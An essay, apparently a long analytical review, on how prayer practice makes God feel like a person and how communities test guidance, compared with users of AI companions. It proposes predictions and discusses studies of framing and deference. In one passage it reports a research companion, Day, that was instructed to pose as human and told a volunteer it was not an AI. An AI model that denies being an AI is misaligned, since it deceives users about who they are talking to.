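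If this is right, porosity should matter more for people high in absorption. Weisman and Luhrmann found this interaction, but it was small (0.05 to 0.06) and mostly disappeared when they corrected for the few people who reported a great many experiences. They advise caution about the result, and the 2021 studies did not find it. The evidence that absorption and porosity are each associated with spiritual experience is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this account of how they combine.

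Other research has produced similar findings on absorption and practice. *Absorption, Mentalizing, and Mysticism* (2017) covers two exploratory studies of 269 meditators and 123 students. In the first, people reported more mystical experience if they practised more each week, scored higher on absorption, or were better at working out what others think and feel.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the randomised trial. The Mind & Life Institute's *cultivating mental imagery through prayer* describes Lifshitz's plan to assign 60 Christians to four weeks of either imaginative prayer or Bible study. The plan includes perceptual tests of imagery, which would rely less on what people say about their own minds.

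### Does practice really cause the change?

Only the trial can test cause and effect, because the other studies are correlational. Someone who has heard a spirit speak has good reason to conclude that minds are porous, so the experience could produce the belief as easily as the reverse. Weisman and Luhrmann read their results as "echoes of causal relationships", but they can't determine from a single survey which came first.

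The trial's most serious problem is that expectation may have shaped the volunteers' answers. Those in the prayer group knew what they were practising, and they had spent a month following instructions to talk with Jesus and imagine him beside them. When the interviewer then asked whether they had experienced God more like a person, some may have said yes because that was plainly the point of the exercise. Luhrmann and Morgain also acknowledge that asking so carefully about unusual experiences beforehand had in effect primed people to look out for them.

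The results are only limited evidence against the possibility that volunteers just wanted to please the researchers. If they did, the prayer group should have given more positive answers to every question, but it reported no more thoughts from God than the lecture group, and fewer messages through scripture. Almost everyone in both groups already heard from God, however, so there was little room for an increase on that question. Each group also reported more of whatever its own recordings had covered, which would happen with either a training effect or an expectation effect.

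If expectation influenced the results, that wouldn't refute Luhrmann, because expectation is part of what she means by kindling. But it would still be unclear which part of the recordings influenced the results. The recordings combined sensory imagery, conversation with Jesus and comforting memories, and no group in the trial received only one of these. This gap matters when applying the findings to chatbots, because a chatbot offers conversation without training in imagery.

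Nearly all the outcomes are self-reports, which is unavoidable for a felt presence but makes the coding important. Morgain did most of the coding and knew which group each person was in, because people kept mentioning what they had done. Luhrmann checked the codes without knowing the groups. Three other coders, who also didn't know the groups, coded the unusual sensory experiences. The researchers compared the groups on dozens of questions, so a few of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The result for God as a person is too large to explain that way, since a difference at least that large would occur less than once in a thousand times if the groups didn't really differ.

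The absorption questionnaire partly overlaps with what it is used to predict. Someone who says they often sense a person's presence before seeing them is already describing something close to a spiritual presence. The Porosity Scale has a similar problem, because people who don't believe in spirits will deny both that spirits read thoughts and that a spirit has spoken to them. The stories about angry or envious neighbours are a cleaner test because people can answer questions about them without believing in spirits, and those answers still predicted spiritual experiences well.

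It is also unclear exactly what the Absorption Scale measures. Tellegen was originally looking for traits that predict how easily someone can be hypnotised. The review *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience* links absorption with suggestibility and proneness to hallucinations. According to *Spontaneous Spiritual Awakenings*, absorption also predicts how strongly people respond to psilocybin and LSD. Weisman and Luhrmann looked for groups of related questions within the scale but found no stable pattern across samples. High scorers might have richer inner lives, be more responsive to suggestion, or just be more inclined to describe an experience as strange.

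Weisman and Luhrmann ruled out one simple version of that last possibility. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise all their scores at once. To check for this, the researchers included two unrelated questionnaires, one about enjoying hard thinking and one about feeling in control of life. Both predicted spiritual experiences less well than porosity and absorption did, even when the researchers dropped the negatively worded questions that would hide a habit of agreeing.

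Self-selection limits how far the trial's results apply. Random assignment makes the comparison between its two groups fair, but everyone in both groups had answered an advertisement about spiritual transformation, and nearly all already believed that God communicated with them. The trial can't show how the same recordings would affect someone who lacked that belief or had no wish to change. People who take up a contemplative practice may already differ from others. *Immersion, Absorption, and Spiritual Experience* cites a study in which meditators averaged 23 on the Absorption Scale and non-meditators 18, though meditation could also have raised the meditators' scores.

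A month of imaginative prayer probably makes God feel more like a person to believers who want that. The effect was large, was still visible a month later, and was consistent with what Luhrmann had seen in churches for years. It is much less certain that the practice produces voices and visions, or that it works through vivid imagery.

### Guidance and obedience

None of these studies measured whether people did what they thought God wanted. The trial's closest measure was a question about whether God had given the person feelings or sensations "to guide you", or whether they had been physically aware of his presence. The prayer group reported such events more often, but someone who had felt God's presence without receiving any guidance could also answer yes.

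Some people in the interviews did act on what they heard. One woman was in a shop when words came into her head telling her to buy a card for her aunt. She took them to be from God "because I didn't gear it up or anything". This is the kind of unplanned reply that Tresch considers decisive, and it included an instruction. But a card costs little, and she may well have thought it a good idea anyway. A man on his first visit to a church heard God say three times that he loved him, and decided on the spot to keep attending. He described this before the trial started, so the recordings couldn't have influenced his decision.

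In Raz's terms, authority would show up when guidance conflicted with the person's own reasons. The researchers had no record that would identify such cases. They could have asked volunteers at the start to write down a decision they were facing and which way they were leaning, then checked a month later whether any guidance had overridden that. Of their measures, thoughts from God are the most likely to contain a specific instruction. The two groups reported these equally often, even though the share of people who had come to experience God more like a person was twice as large in the prayer group.

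## How a sensed presence comes to guide decisions, and how communities check it

In Tresch and Luhrmann's conversation, Luhrmann says that experiences of a presence "have a kind of authority". Stanford Magazine reports that members of the churches she studied took God's advice on everything from which job to choose to which shampoo to buy. In *How Do You Hear God’s Voice?*, Luhrmann mentions people who said God had told them where to go to school and whether to volunteer in a daycare. Elaine, who led the Bible-study group that Luhrmann joined, heard the words "Start a school" while praying, according to *Does Knowing God Just Take Practice?* (2020), an essay by a critic who grew up in an evangelical church in England.

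Occasionally someone changes their whole life this way. In September 1946 Mother Teresa, then a teaching nun in Calcutta, was on a train to Darjeeling when she felt Jesus call her to leave the convent and live among the poor. She needed the agreement of the archbishop of Calcutta before she could act on the call, and persuading him took about a year. By 1950 she had founded a new religious order.

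Dein and Cook (2015), in *God put a thought into my mind*, interviewed eight members of an evangelical church in East London about how God communicated with them. Most of the messages were thoughts about everyday matters, and they often gave direction. All eight said they could choose whether to obey. The vicar had picked them partly because he knew they weren't mentally ill, so the group was unlikely to include people who felt compelled by a voice. Being free to disobey is also compatible with authority in Raz's sense. A driver can ignore a police officer's signal and still think that it settles what she should do.

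A believer has an unusually strong reason to let God make decisions for her. She thinks that he knows more about her life than she does and wants what is best for her, which is roughly what Raz's normal justification thesis requires. So once she has concluded that God wants her to move to Denver, she has little left to consider. She can still doubt whether the thought came from God, and religious communities have developed tests for deciding this, a process they call discernment.

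### What the Vineyard's tests can catch

When Luhrmann asked members of the Vineyard how they knew that God was speaking, they kept returning to the same four questions, though nobody gave her a set of rules. The critic's essay lists the questions. Was the thought spontaneous and unlike what they would normally think? Was it the kind of thing God would say, and consistent with the Bible? Had other people praying about the same matter heard something similar? Did it bring a sense of peace?

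Asking whether a thought was unexpected helps a believer set aside what she has been telling herself all week, but it doesn't show where a surprising thought came from. In a talk transcribed by Amara, Luhrmann describes a woman who was receiving prayer when the phrase "go to Kansas" flashed into her mind. Her parents lived in Kansas and she had been idly thinking about visiting them, so the phrase had an obvious ordinary source. One of Dein and Cook's interviewees, a vicar called Martin, was talking to a distressed friend when the thought came to him that the friend was troubled by homosexual urges. He attributed the thought to God and said he'd had no reason to be thinking it, but people learn a good deal about their friends without realizing it.

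Surprise does show that the person didn't set out to have the experience. In *Hearing spiritually significant voices*, Christians who heard voices reported almost no ability to predict them or bring them on. But when people use surprise to decide which suggestions to follow, they favour those they wouldn't have come up with themselves, including some that their own reasons barely support.

The test of scripture and God's character probably prevents the most harm. Luhrmann says the Vineyard's God only wants the best for people and would never tell them to hurt themselves, so a member who hears a voice telling her to stop eating has grounds to dismiss it at once. Understanding Voices' *Hearing the voice of God* adds that believers hold that nobody should trust a voice that contradicts scripture. But the test can't settle a choice between Denver and Chicago, because neither answer contradicts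 the Bible. Members also read the Bible for personal direction. In a house group Luhrmann attended, people studying the Book of Judges asked what the passage meant for them, including whether to visit a sister. Someone who reads that way can often find support for what she already wanted to do.

Other people can supply information that the believer lacks or would rather not think about. Jenny, one of five British Baptists in *Living in a World With God*, said she needed "a second opinion" before she could tell that a thought was God's. A friend might remember, for example, that Jenny was just as sure about her last two jobs. But a second opinion is more useful the more independent it is. Luhrmann's prayer group prayed for Elaine's job interviews week after week, and by the end everyone presumably hoped for the same answer. The test would be stricter if each person wrote down what they had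 heard in prayer before Elaine told them what she had heard.

The church also asked members to check their interpretation against circumstances. Events can refute a definite prediction, such as that Elaine will get the job, but they are weak evidence against "God wants me in Denver", because the believer can read a miserable first year there as a trial God intended for her.

Requiring a sense of peace rules out voices that frighten or insult the person. Christianity Today's *Coffee with Jesus* (2012) notes that Luhrmann treats discernment as one of the main differences between these churchgoers and people with psychosis. The test is much weaker for ordinary decisions, since a woman who has agonised for a month may feel peaceful once she has picked any option. Another Christianity Today article warns that believers struggle to separate natural feelings from the leading of the Spirit, and urges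 them to check any "sense of God's leading" against scripture. Relying on peace can also lead someone to reject a good decision, such as telling her husband about a hidden debt, because it feels dreadful.

The critic's essay objects that the four tests are circular, because a believer cannot step outside her relationship with God to verify it. This is a good objection to treating a thought as proven to be from God because it passes the tests. It is less damaging if the tests are only used to reject bad advice, which they can do whether or not God exists. An atheist could sensibly ignore any impulse that is cruel, goes against her principles and alarms her friends.

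How strictly people apply the tests is harder to establish. Luhrmann observed that experienced members became more careful, even though kindling makes these experiences come more easily with practice. The more clearly people felt they could hear God, the more they talked about their own "stuff" getting in the way, and the more sceptical they could be about particular messages, especially other people's. This is a fieldworker's impression, not a count of rejected messages. The individual also made the final decision, as Christianity Today points out, so a member who had set her heart on Denver could keep asking friends until one agreed.

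### Ignatian rules and the Quaker clearness committee

Ignatius of Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits, was more suspicious of pleasant feelings. His *Spiritual Exercises* include rules for telling which thoughts and feelings come from God. He distinguishes consolation, in which a person feels drawn towards God, from desolation, in which she feels gloomy and restless. He advises her not to change a decision during desolation if she made it in a better state. But consolation can mislead her too, so he tells her to follow a train of thought to its end and distrust it if it ends somewhere worse than it began. Even when she is sure that a consolation came from God, she should separate that moment from the hours afterwards, when she is still elated and may be adding plans of her own.

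If no clear feeling comes, Ignatius asks her to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option. She also imagines what she would advise a stranger to do and, if she were dying, which choice she would wish she had made. Ignatius tells the director who accompanies her through the exercises not to push her either way.

These rules protect people from decisions made in a bad week or out of brief enthusiasm, but they are less useful against a bias that never changes. Someone who has wanted to please her father since childhood may feel the same calm about law school every time she checks.

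According to Commonweal, a few Vineyard members did an adapted version of the exercises. Luhrmann's director told the group to notice times when they felt peaceful or happy, or made an unexpected emotional connection with someone, and said, in effect, "That is God" about all of them. Commonweal's reviewer objects that Ignatius thought it a mistake to tie God to one's own desires, and warns against private religious experience without the discipline of a deeper tradition. The objection seems fair as far as decisions go, because a believer who equates peace and happiness with God loses Ignatius's main protection against wishful thinking.

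Quakers use a group instead of a director. Early Quaker meetings appointed committees to check that couples who wanted to marry were clear to do so. The modern clearness committee, which the American educator Parker Palmer did much to popularise, helps with any personal decision. The person making the decision writes out the problem and invites about five or six people she trusts. They sit with her for two or three hours, with long silences, and may ask only honest, open questions. They can ask "What did you enjoy about teaching?" but not "Wouldn't you be happier teaching?", which is advice phrased as a question. They keep everything confidential.

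The committee can expose a contradiction or a reason she has been avoiding, and because nobody may recommend anything, the members' own preferences are less likely to influence her. In Raz's terms, she still weighs the reasons herself. But the same rule means that a member who thinks she is about to ruin her life isn't supposed to say so. She also chooses the members and can leave out awkward facts. Mother Teresa's archbishop was a much stronger check because he could have refused her outright, but if he had been wrong, she would have been stuck with his mistake.

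Both procedures have a long history, which is some evidence that people find them helpful, but not that the procedures led to better decisions than people would have made alone.

### Leaving a problem to God, or sharing it

While discernment concerns single messages, the psychologist Kenneth Pargament studied believers' habits, particularly how much of the work of solving a problem they leave to God. In *Religion and the Problem-Solving Process*, Pargament, Kennell and colleagues (1988) wrote questionnaire scales for three possible styles of problem solving and gave them to 197 church members. A factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, clearly separated the three styles.

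| Style | What a person with this style says about a problem | Link with competence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-directing | She makes her choice without God's input | Higher |
| Deferring | She lets God decide instead of looking for the right solution herself | Lower |
| Collaborative | She and God work on it together as partners | Higher |

Competence here included self-esteem and a sense of control over one's life. The study measured everything at one time, so it can't establish that leaving decisions to God makes people less capable. People who already feel unable to cope have more reason to hand a problem over. Fruchter (2018), in *Religious Problem-Solving as Pragmatic Theology*, adds that competence of this kind partly consists of self-reliance, so people with a deferring style were always likely to score badly on it.

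Later findings are more favorable to deferring. Fruchter reports that, except in competence, people with deferring and collaborative styles have such similar outcomes that some researchers combine the two groups. In a 1991 study by Schaefer and Gorsuch, both styles were associated with less anxiety than the self-directing style. Self-directing people were also more likely to describe God as distant or even false, so Fruchter suspects that some of them were going through a crisis of faith, which could explain their anxiety. She doesn't think the evidence strongly supports Pargament's view that collaboration is the more mature form of religion.

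People with the self-directing style can believe that God has every right to direct them and still not ask him what to do. Pargament's church members were Presbyterians and Lutherans who attended services regularly, and one of them explained that God had given him the skills to solve his problems himself. Later studies found the same style among pastors.

Pargament's scales don't fully measure authority. His questions about deferring describe something close to deference, but a woman who describes herself and God as partners might still do what God says whenever they disagree. The questionnaire measures how she sees the relationship, and she could honestly answer "partners" if they had never disagreed.

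### Why God so often agrees

Believers may rarely think that God disagrees with them. In *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009), the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues reported seven studies of where people get their ideas about God's opinions. The first four were surveys, whose participants included Boston rail commuters, university students and a national sample of Americans. People gave their own views on issues such as abortion and the death penalty, then estimated the views of God, the average American and public figures like Bill Gates. Their own views matched those they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to anyone else.

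That could mean that believers take their views from God. To find out, Epley's team changed people's own views and checked whether their estimates of God's views changed too. *Creating God in one's own image* (Yong, 2009) describes two of the studies. In one, some of 145 volunteers read a strong argument for affirmative action and a weak one against it, while others read a weak argument for it and a strong one against. Those who read the strong argument in favour became more supportive and more likely to think that God was in favour. In the other, 59 people wrote and delivered a speech about the death penalty that either matched or opposed their own view. Their attitudes shifted towards the position they had argued, and so did their estimates of God's attitude, but not their estimates of other people's attitudes.

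In the last study, 17 people answered similar questions in a brain scanner. A region associated with thinking about oneself was about as active when they considered God's views as when they considered their own, and less active when they considered the average American's views. The two persuasion experiments are much better evidence, because they changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2018) cite later work by Ross, Lelkes and Russell as showing that American adults see God's ideological beliefs as especially similar to their own.

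This makes the test of God's character less reliable. If a believer's idea of what God would say partly follows her own views, a suggestion she likes will tend to pass. The effect resembles sycophancy, except that the agreement comes from the believer herself.

The studies leave open the possibility that God's guidance sometimes changes a decision. The researchers asked volunteers, nearly all of them American Christians, to estimate God's opinion on public controversies, on which most people already have a view. Estimating God's opinion is also different from having a thought that seems to come from him. According to the University of Chicago's *Study*, the researchers accept that God's presumed beliefs might still guide people who are unsure of their own. A woman torn between two jobs has no settled view to project, and a sudden phrase during prayer could well decide her choice.

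Guidance can do harm even when it only repeats what someone already wanted, because she may stop questioning the decision. Her friends will also find it much harder to argue with "I feel God calling me to Denver" than with "I want to move to Denver".

### Divination: a source with no stake in the answer

Many societies have looked for guidance that nobody's wishes could influence. Evans-Pritchard's *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), the book whose fieldwork Luhrmann set out to repeat in London, describes the most famous example. A Zande man who suspected a neighbour of bewitching him would have poison given to a chicken while someone told the poison to kill the bird if the neighbour was guilty. They then gave poison to a second chicken and reversed the instruction, so this bird had to survive to confirm guilt. People also consulted the poison about adultery, marriages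 and where to build a house.

The second chicken exposes a batch of poison so strong that it kills every bird, or so weak that it kills none, but it does little to rule out luck. If each chicken had an even chance of dying, the two tests would give the same verdict half the time, and the Azande would be confident in a verdict produced by chance.

In a 2020 article, Boyer argues that people accept divination because the verdict doesn't appear to come from a person. They normally discount a claim when the speaker has something to gain. If an elder names the witch, everyone asks what he has against the accused. When the verdict appears to come from poison, cards or a pattern of shells, listeners have nobody's motives to suspect, and both sides of a quarrel can accept it without giving in to each other. The Azande thought similarly about their oracles. One of them used termites, which answered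 by eating one of two branches. Evans-Pritchard reports that the Azande trusted termites more than a small wooden board that a man rubbed with his hand, partly because termites don't hear village gossip.

An unplanned thought in prayer gains weight in a similar way, because it seems to come from outside the believer's own wishes, just as the chicken's death seems to come from outside everyone's. Epley's results suggest that the believer's thought is often less independent of her wishes than it seems. The chicken's death is impartial, but it carries no information about the neighbour. Impartiality is a reason to let a source break a tie, but people easily mistake it for evidence that the source is right.

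An oracle procedure can be biased even when the poison's effect is impartial, because people choose which question to ask and which suspects to name. Among the Azande, men excluded women from the poison oracle, and a prince's oracle overruled a commoner's.

### When people trust the speaker, and when leaders control the tests

Guidance also comes through people who claim a special connection to God. In *The power of charisma* (2011), Uffe Schjoedt and colleagues studied what happens in listeners' brains when they believe such a claim. They scanned about 20 devout Christians and a similar number of non-believers as they listened to recorded prayers. The researchers told them that some speakers were non-Christians, some ordinary Christians and some Christians with healing powers. In fact, all the speakers were ordinary Christians.

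When the Christians thought they were hearing a healer, activity fell in parts of the frontal cortex that people use for planning, attention and evaluating information. Those with a larger fall later rated the speaker as more charismatic and said they had felt God's presence more strongly. This may not mean that believers switch off their critical faculties for a healer, although *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a 2026 review, still describes the result as a "suspension of critical evaluation".

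The scans alone can't show that listeners scrutinised the prayers less. The same frontal areas are involved in many different tasks, so reduced activity could mean less scrutiny, or it could mean that the listener was relaxed, absorbed in the prayer, or finding it easy to follow. The researchers would have needed a behavioural measure to tell these apart, such as putting a false statement into some prayers and seeing who noticed. There is also no reliable brain signature of Christian belief. *Neural correlates of religious behavior related to Christianity*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, found no significant results in its separate analyses of Christian subjects at the threshold it had set. The experiment does show that a label alone changed how believers responded to a speaker, but it is unknown whether the label also made them more obedient.

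If a label can have that much influence, it matters who assigns it. At the East London church, the worship leader invited people to the front to share what God had told them. Once, several people reported dreams of barbed wire and walls, and the leader explained that God wanted the congregation to break down boundaries, including those between Jew and Gentile. The message was benign, but it wasn't in the dreams. Dein and Cook also describe Blood-n-Fire, a Pentecostal movement in the southern United States where the founder had to approve members' prophecies before they counted. A founder could use that power to stop dangerous prophecies or, if he were dishonest, inconvenient ones, and his followers would have trouble telling the difference.

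The tests can fail together, as they did for some listeners of the American radio preacher Harold Camping. Camping calculated from the Bible that believers would be taken up to heaven on 21 May 2011, and some of his listeners left their jobs or spent their savings on spreading the news. Checking against scripture didn't protect them, because they were relying on his reading of it. Asking other Christians might have helped, since most thought he was wrong, but Camping had taught for years that God had finished with the churches and that true believers should leave them. When nothing happened that day, he said believers would be taken up on 21 October instead, which he had already named as the day the world would end. The following year he admitted he had been wrong to set dates.

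For Luhrmann, the warning sign is a group whose members can't get an outside viewpoint. Members of Heaven's Gate could leave their house only in pairs, so nobody had a private conversation with an outsider. Members of the Vineyard, by contrast, came and went, and Luhrmann had heard, though she wasn't sure it was true, that Californians change churches every three to five years. A member who stops trusting the people who taught her how to answer a question can therefore ask it elsewhere.

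## Which parts of this training an AI companion reproduces

Newcomers to the Vineyard needed months to learn to recognise a reply from God. This was the hardest part of the training Luhrmann described, and users of an AI companion skip it because the companion answers at once in plain words. The other parts made God feel like a person, and some also kept his supposed advice from doing much damage. An AI companion reproduces these other parts to varying degrees.

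| Part of the training | In a Vineyard church | With an AI companion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared story and persona | Everyone knows the same God from the same Bible | A name, a manner and a record of past chats, which usually only one user knows |
| Daily practice | Half an hour of prayer, much of it spent imagining | Chats of any length, which take little imagination |
| Unplanned replies | An occasional thought that the believer learns to pick out from her own | Every reply, in words the user didn't write |
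| Treatment as a person | She pours God a cup of coffee and imagines his side of the conversation | She names the companion, thanks it and argues with it, and it answers in kind |
| Community | Other members pray with her and say aloud what they think God is saying | She usually chats alone, though she can join a forum |
| Tests of the advice | Scripture, God's character, other members, a sense of peace | None, unless she or the company adds one |

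### Unplanned replies

Tresch thought an unplanned reply was decisive in making a believer sense another mind in prayer, because she has supplied everything else herself. A companion's user plans none of its replies, so by that standard she should sense another mind from the first message. But many users regard AI as just a tool. People probably get used to ordinary replies within a few chats, and after that only a reply that breaks the pattern seems to come from another mind.

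Interviews fit this explanation. In late 2025, Lee, Bo and colleagues interviewed 13 people in close relationships with chatbots, surveyed 43, and analysed nearly 42,000 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI for *Large Language Lovers* (2026). People saw more agency in companions that disagreed with them, and some counted being "called out" by their companion as a milestone. Others mentioned their companion picking its own name, getting angry when they questioned its agency, or suddenly calling them "wife" or "husband". None of the 13 interviewees had set out to start a romance with a chatbot. These small samples of committed users show what people take as a sign of agency, but not how common the experience is.

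In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for about a month with a companion called Day. In one mode, Day kept digging into a subject even when the person tried to drop it. In the other, it acted bored and changed the subject. One participant said it had "a mind of its own". Persistence made Day seem more intentional and sometimes left people feeling pushed. They read sudden changes of subject as Day deliberately taking over.

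But Yun and colleagues had written both behaviours into Day's instructions. A surprising reply from a companion may come from a sentence an employee typed, whereas a surprising thought in prayer comes from the believer's own mind or, if she is right, from God. Yun and colleagues also instructed Day to present itself as human, and when one volunteer asked how an AI could eat pizza, it replied that it wasn't an AI.

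Companions tend to agree with their users, so a rare objection stands out. If Ana's companion has taken her side for six weeks and then tells her she is being unfair to her boss, she may well feel that she is talking to somebody. Designers who train a companion to flatter less should improve its advice, but they may also lead users to see it as more of an agent.

Malfunctions can have the same effect. *From chatbots to astral intelligences* (Treasure, 2025) describes online discussions in which people take glitches as signs of a spirit or an independent mind. Certain strings of text, called glitch tokens, make a language model produce cryptic phrases or refuse a simple request. One of them, "Leilan", inspired a website that publishes messages from a goddess of that name. The site is presented as visionary fiction, and Treasure finds it hard to tell how serious its followers are.

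Treasure also talked to William (a pseudonym), a British man who noticed when his phone stopped working and what YouTube recommended, and came to think some force was communicating with him through the screen. He had just used the last of his annual leave on a trip when an advertisement for another destination popped up, and he took it as a sign. His boss refused him unpaid leave, so he quit his job and went. Nothing spiritually significant happened there, and when Treasure met him he was looking to his phone for more signs about what to do next.

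William's decision comes closer to authority in Raz's sense than anything in the prayer studies, because he had obvious reasons not to go. But this is a single case, and it didn't involve a chatbot. His signs came from a phone that couldn't hold a conversation. Videos about near-death experiences had given him a story in which such signs made sense.

### Persona, practice and treatment as a person

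A companion's character is mostly private, whereas the Vineyard's God comes with a public story. Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied wrote their companion's traits into custom instructions, and others preferred to let its character emerge. Many kept documents about the relationship so that they could restore the companion if the software lost its memories. One had saved a statement the companion wrote about itself, "in case I need to remind him". Some companions proposed rituals or imaginary worlds that the pair kept returning to, creating a shared paracosm. It lacks the public detail that Luhrmann thinks makes a private version more powerful, but unlike the Bible, it contains a lot about the user.

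Daily chats are regular enough to count as practice, but they don't train the imagination as the recordings in Luhrmann's trial did. Entrekin (2025) argues in *AI-mediated mystical experiences* that talking to a chatbot can bring about a mystical experience in much the way that guided meditation does. If so, some chats are more like prayer than they seem. But this is a philosopher's argument, and we can't learn from it how often such experiences happen. The effort of prayer may also be part of what makes God feel real, in which case replies that come without effort might produce a weaker sense of presence.

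Treating the companion as a person takes less pretending than having coffee with God, because the companion supplies its own half of the conversation. This can make users feel obligated to it. *'Turing Animism' and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (*Religions*, 2026) describes a study of Replika users who kept chatting partly because they felt that stopping would harm their Replika. They imagined it waiting by its phone for them. Darwall associates this kind of accountability with authority.

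Many of the same users say the companion isn't real. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT, uses the term "bounded personhood" for the combination of deep attachment and denial that the chatbot has real human qualities. This combination resembles what tulpamancers report, and it means that asking users whether they think the AI is a person will miss much of what they experience.

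### Community, tests and the company

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has more than 75,000 members, who compare companions and trade techniques for restoring them. In that respect it works a little like a congregation. But it also discourages some claims. Lee and colleagues had to drop their questions about how human the companions seemed from the version of the survey they posted there, because the questions raised concerns about implying that AI is conscious. People who wanted to discuss "emergent behaviour" on Reddit said others told them they were mentally ill. An opinion piece in UnHerd similarly reports that people in fandom communities describe their companions as symbolic. So a community can teach its members to enjoy a companion's apparent agency without believing in it.

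Other groups teach the opposite. In *An AI Communion of Saints* (Keen, 2026), the journalist Sam Kestenbaum talks about Americans who use ChatGPT to contact spirits. One man in Mississippi says he heard from a spirit called Verya for years before ChatGPT existed, and Verya now has her own Reddit board. These people see the chatbot as a faster Ouija board, not as something alive, so they could still give its words a spirit's authority.

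The Vineyard's tests work badly on a companion. Ana could ask whether its advice is unlike what she would have thought herself, but she didn't write any of it, so it could easily differ. She could also ask whether the advice is typical of the companion, but there is no scripture that fixes its character. A sense of peace is even weaker evidence than it is in prayer, because an agreeable reply will usually bring one. Other people could still help if she tells them, but she may not. One person Lee and colleagues interviewed told their family that they used AI for business.

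Ana does have one advantage over a believer who hears a voice in prayer. Her conversation with the companion is in writing, so she can show a friend exactly what it said and what she had told it beforehand.

An AI company can change overnight what every companion says to its user, while a pastor who changes a church's teaching about God can't change so quickly what every member hears. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people told Lee and colleagues that their companions had less autonomy, which the researchers define as the freedom the platform allows. They said the company had "censored" or "lobotomized" the companion, and mostly didn't conclude that it had lost its own agency or had never had any. They fitted the update into the companion's story, even though it could have reminded them that a company controls the character. Vineyard members did something similar when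 they felt nothing in prayer and said that God didn't show up. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites research in which users experienced a model's withdrawal as a betrayal or even a death.

### Explanations that need no training

Religious training may be the wrong comparison, because people might automatically respond to anything that talks as if it were a social being. *‘Turing Animism’* summarises experiments from the 1990s in which people were polite to computers that did little more than use "I" and "you" or offer praise. If this explanation is right, nearly everyone should perceive agency almost at once, and practice should add little. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick recounts how, after hours of conversation, the biologist Richard Dawkins told Claude that it was conscious, which is far quicker than the process at the Vineyard.

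*‘Turing Animism’* argues that people work out what others feel by imagining what they would have to feel to act the same way, and a companion acts like someone endlessly patient and kind. It calls this a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that sets off an exaggerated response. Many societies have had rules for dealing with spirits and animals as persons, but secular users have none for chatbots, and knowing that a chatbot is a machine does little to protect them. If this is right, customs about how to behave with chatbots should help more than facts about how they work, and people whose culture has such customs should form fewer harmful attachments.

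The article presents no new data and concedes that it can't explain why users respond so differently. It also cites a study by Kleinert and colleagues that fits poorly with its argument. In that study, AI created more closeness than human partners did only when people thought they were talking to a human, so what people believe about the speaker evidently makes some difference.

Attachment is another possible explanation. Lonely or anxious people may find comfort in a companion, come to need it, and see a mind in it because they want it to have one. If so, loneliness and attachment style should matter more than practice or imagination. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, a 21-day trial with 183 people, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found that those with a stronger desire to connect saw the chatbot as more human. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan,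 Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) found that attachment anxiety increased mind attribution, while the assistant's social style barely affected it. However, language models simulated the users in that study, so the result may reflect text about attachment in the models' training data.

Habit would be an even simpler explanation for continued use. If Ana opens the app whenever she gets into bed, getting into bed may prompt her to open it, whatever she thinks of the companion. In that case, changing her routine should reduce her use, but changing the companion's persona shouldn't, and she needn't come to see the companion as more of an agent. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes deep attachment as the mark of one of the three types, which suggests that people can become addicted without it.

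Finally, people may follow AI advice because they reasonably think the AI knows more than they do. If so, they should follow it more when it seems competent and less when it makes mistakes, and whether it seems to have feelings shouldn't matter. There is good evidence for this explanation on factual questions. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* reports that people who thought a model more intelligent were much more likely to take its advice. Those who attributed more feelings to it were slightly less likely to, and there was strong evidence against a positive link between attributing consciousness to it and taking its advice. According to research cited in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, a model seems conscious to people mainly when it reflects on itself and expresses emotion, and less because it seems knowledgeable. So a companion could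 seem more like a person without seeming more reliable.

Reasonable trust explains less about Ana's job, because she has no record of how the companion's earlier advice turned out.

### Five predictions

If Luhrmann's account of religious practice carries over to companions, the following should be true.

1. Perceived agency grows with practice. God came to feel more like a person over a month of imaginative prayer, so people who talk to a companion about their lives every day should sense more of a someone after a month than in the first week. A level that starts high and stays flat, or falls as the novelty wears off, would count against this.
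2. It grows more in people high in absorption. They had the more vivid experience of God at the same amount of prayer. The prediction fails if absorption scores from before people start using a companion have no relation to how much their perceived agency grows.
3. Framing and community strengthen it. Churches differ in where they tell members to look for God, and their members' experiences differ too. It would count against this if people saw the same agency in a companion however others described it and whatever group they joined, or if any difference vanished with use.
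4. Presence alone does not produce obedience. Believers who sensed God still said they could choose whether to obey. The contrary result would be a trial in which researchers made a companion seem more like a person, kept its advice the same, and found that users abandoned their own stated preference more often.
5. Outside checks limit deference. Discernment lets other people and other standards catch some bad guidance. If users who discuss a companion's bad advice with a friend follow it as often as those who decide alone, the prediction is wrong.

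Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the best experiment on framing so far, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. Everyone then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired, on a seven-point scale. Ratings averaged 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 in the others. For emotional capacities, the companion group's average was higher (2.15 against 1.62) but still near the bottom of the scale. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video mentioned, and it appeared again nine months later with 604 new participants.

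Chen and colleagues also asked the second group eight factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and showed them answers from a fictitious model. Half the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People gave the same answer as the model 77% of the time after the companion video and 74% to 76% in the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the machine video made people warier of self-contradictory answers.

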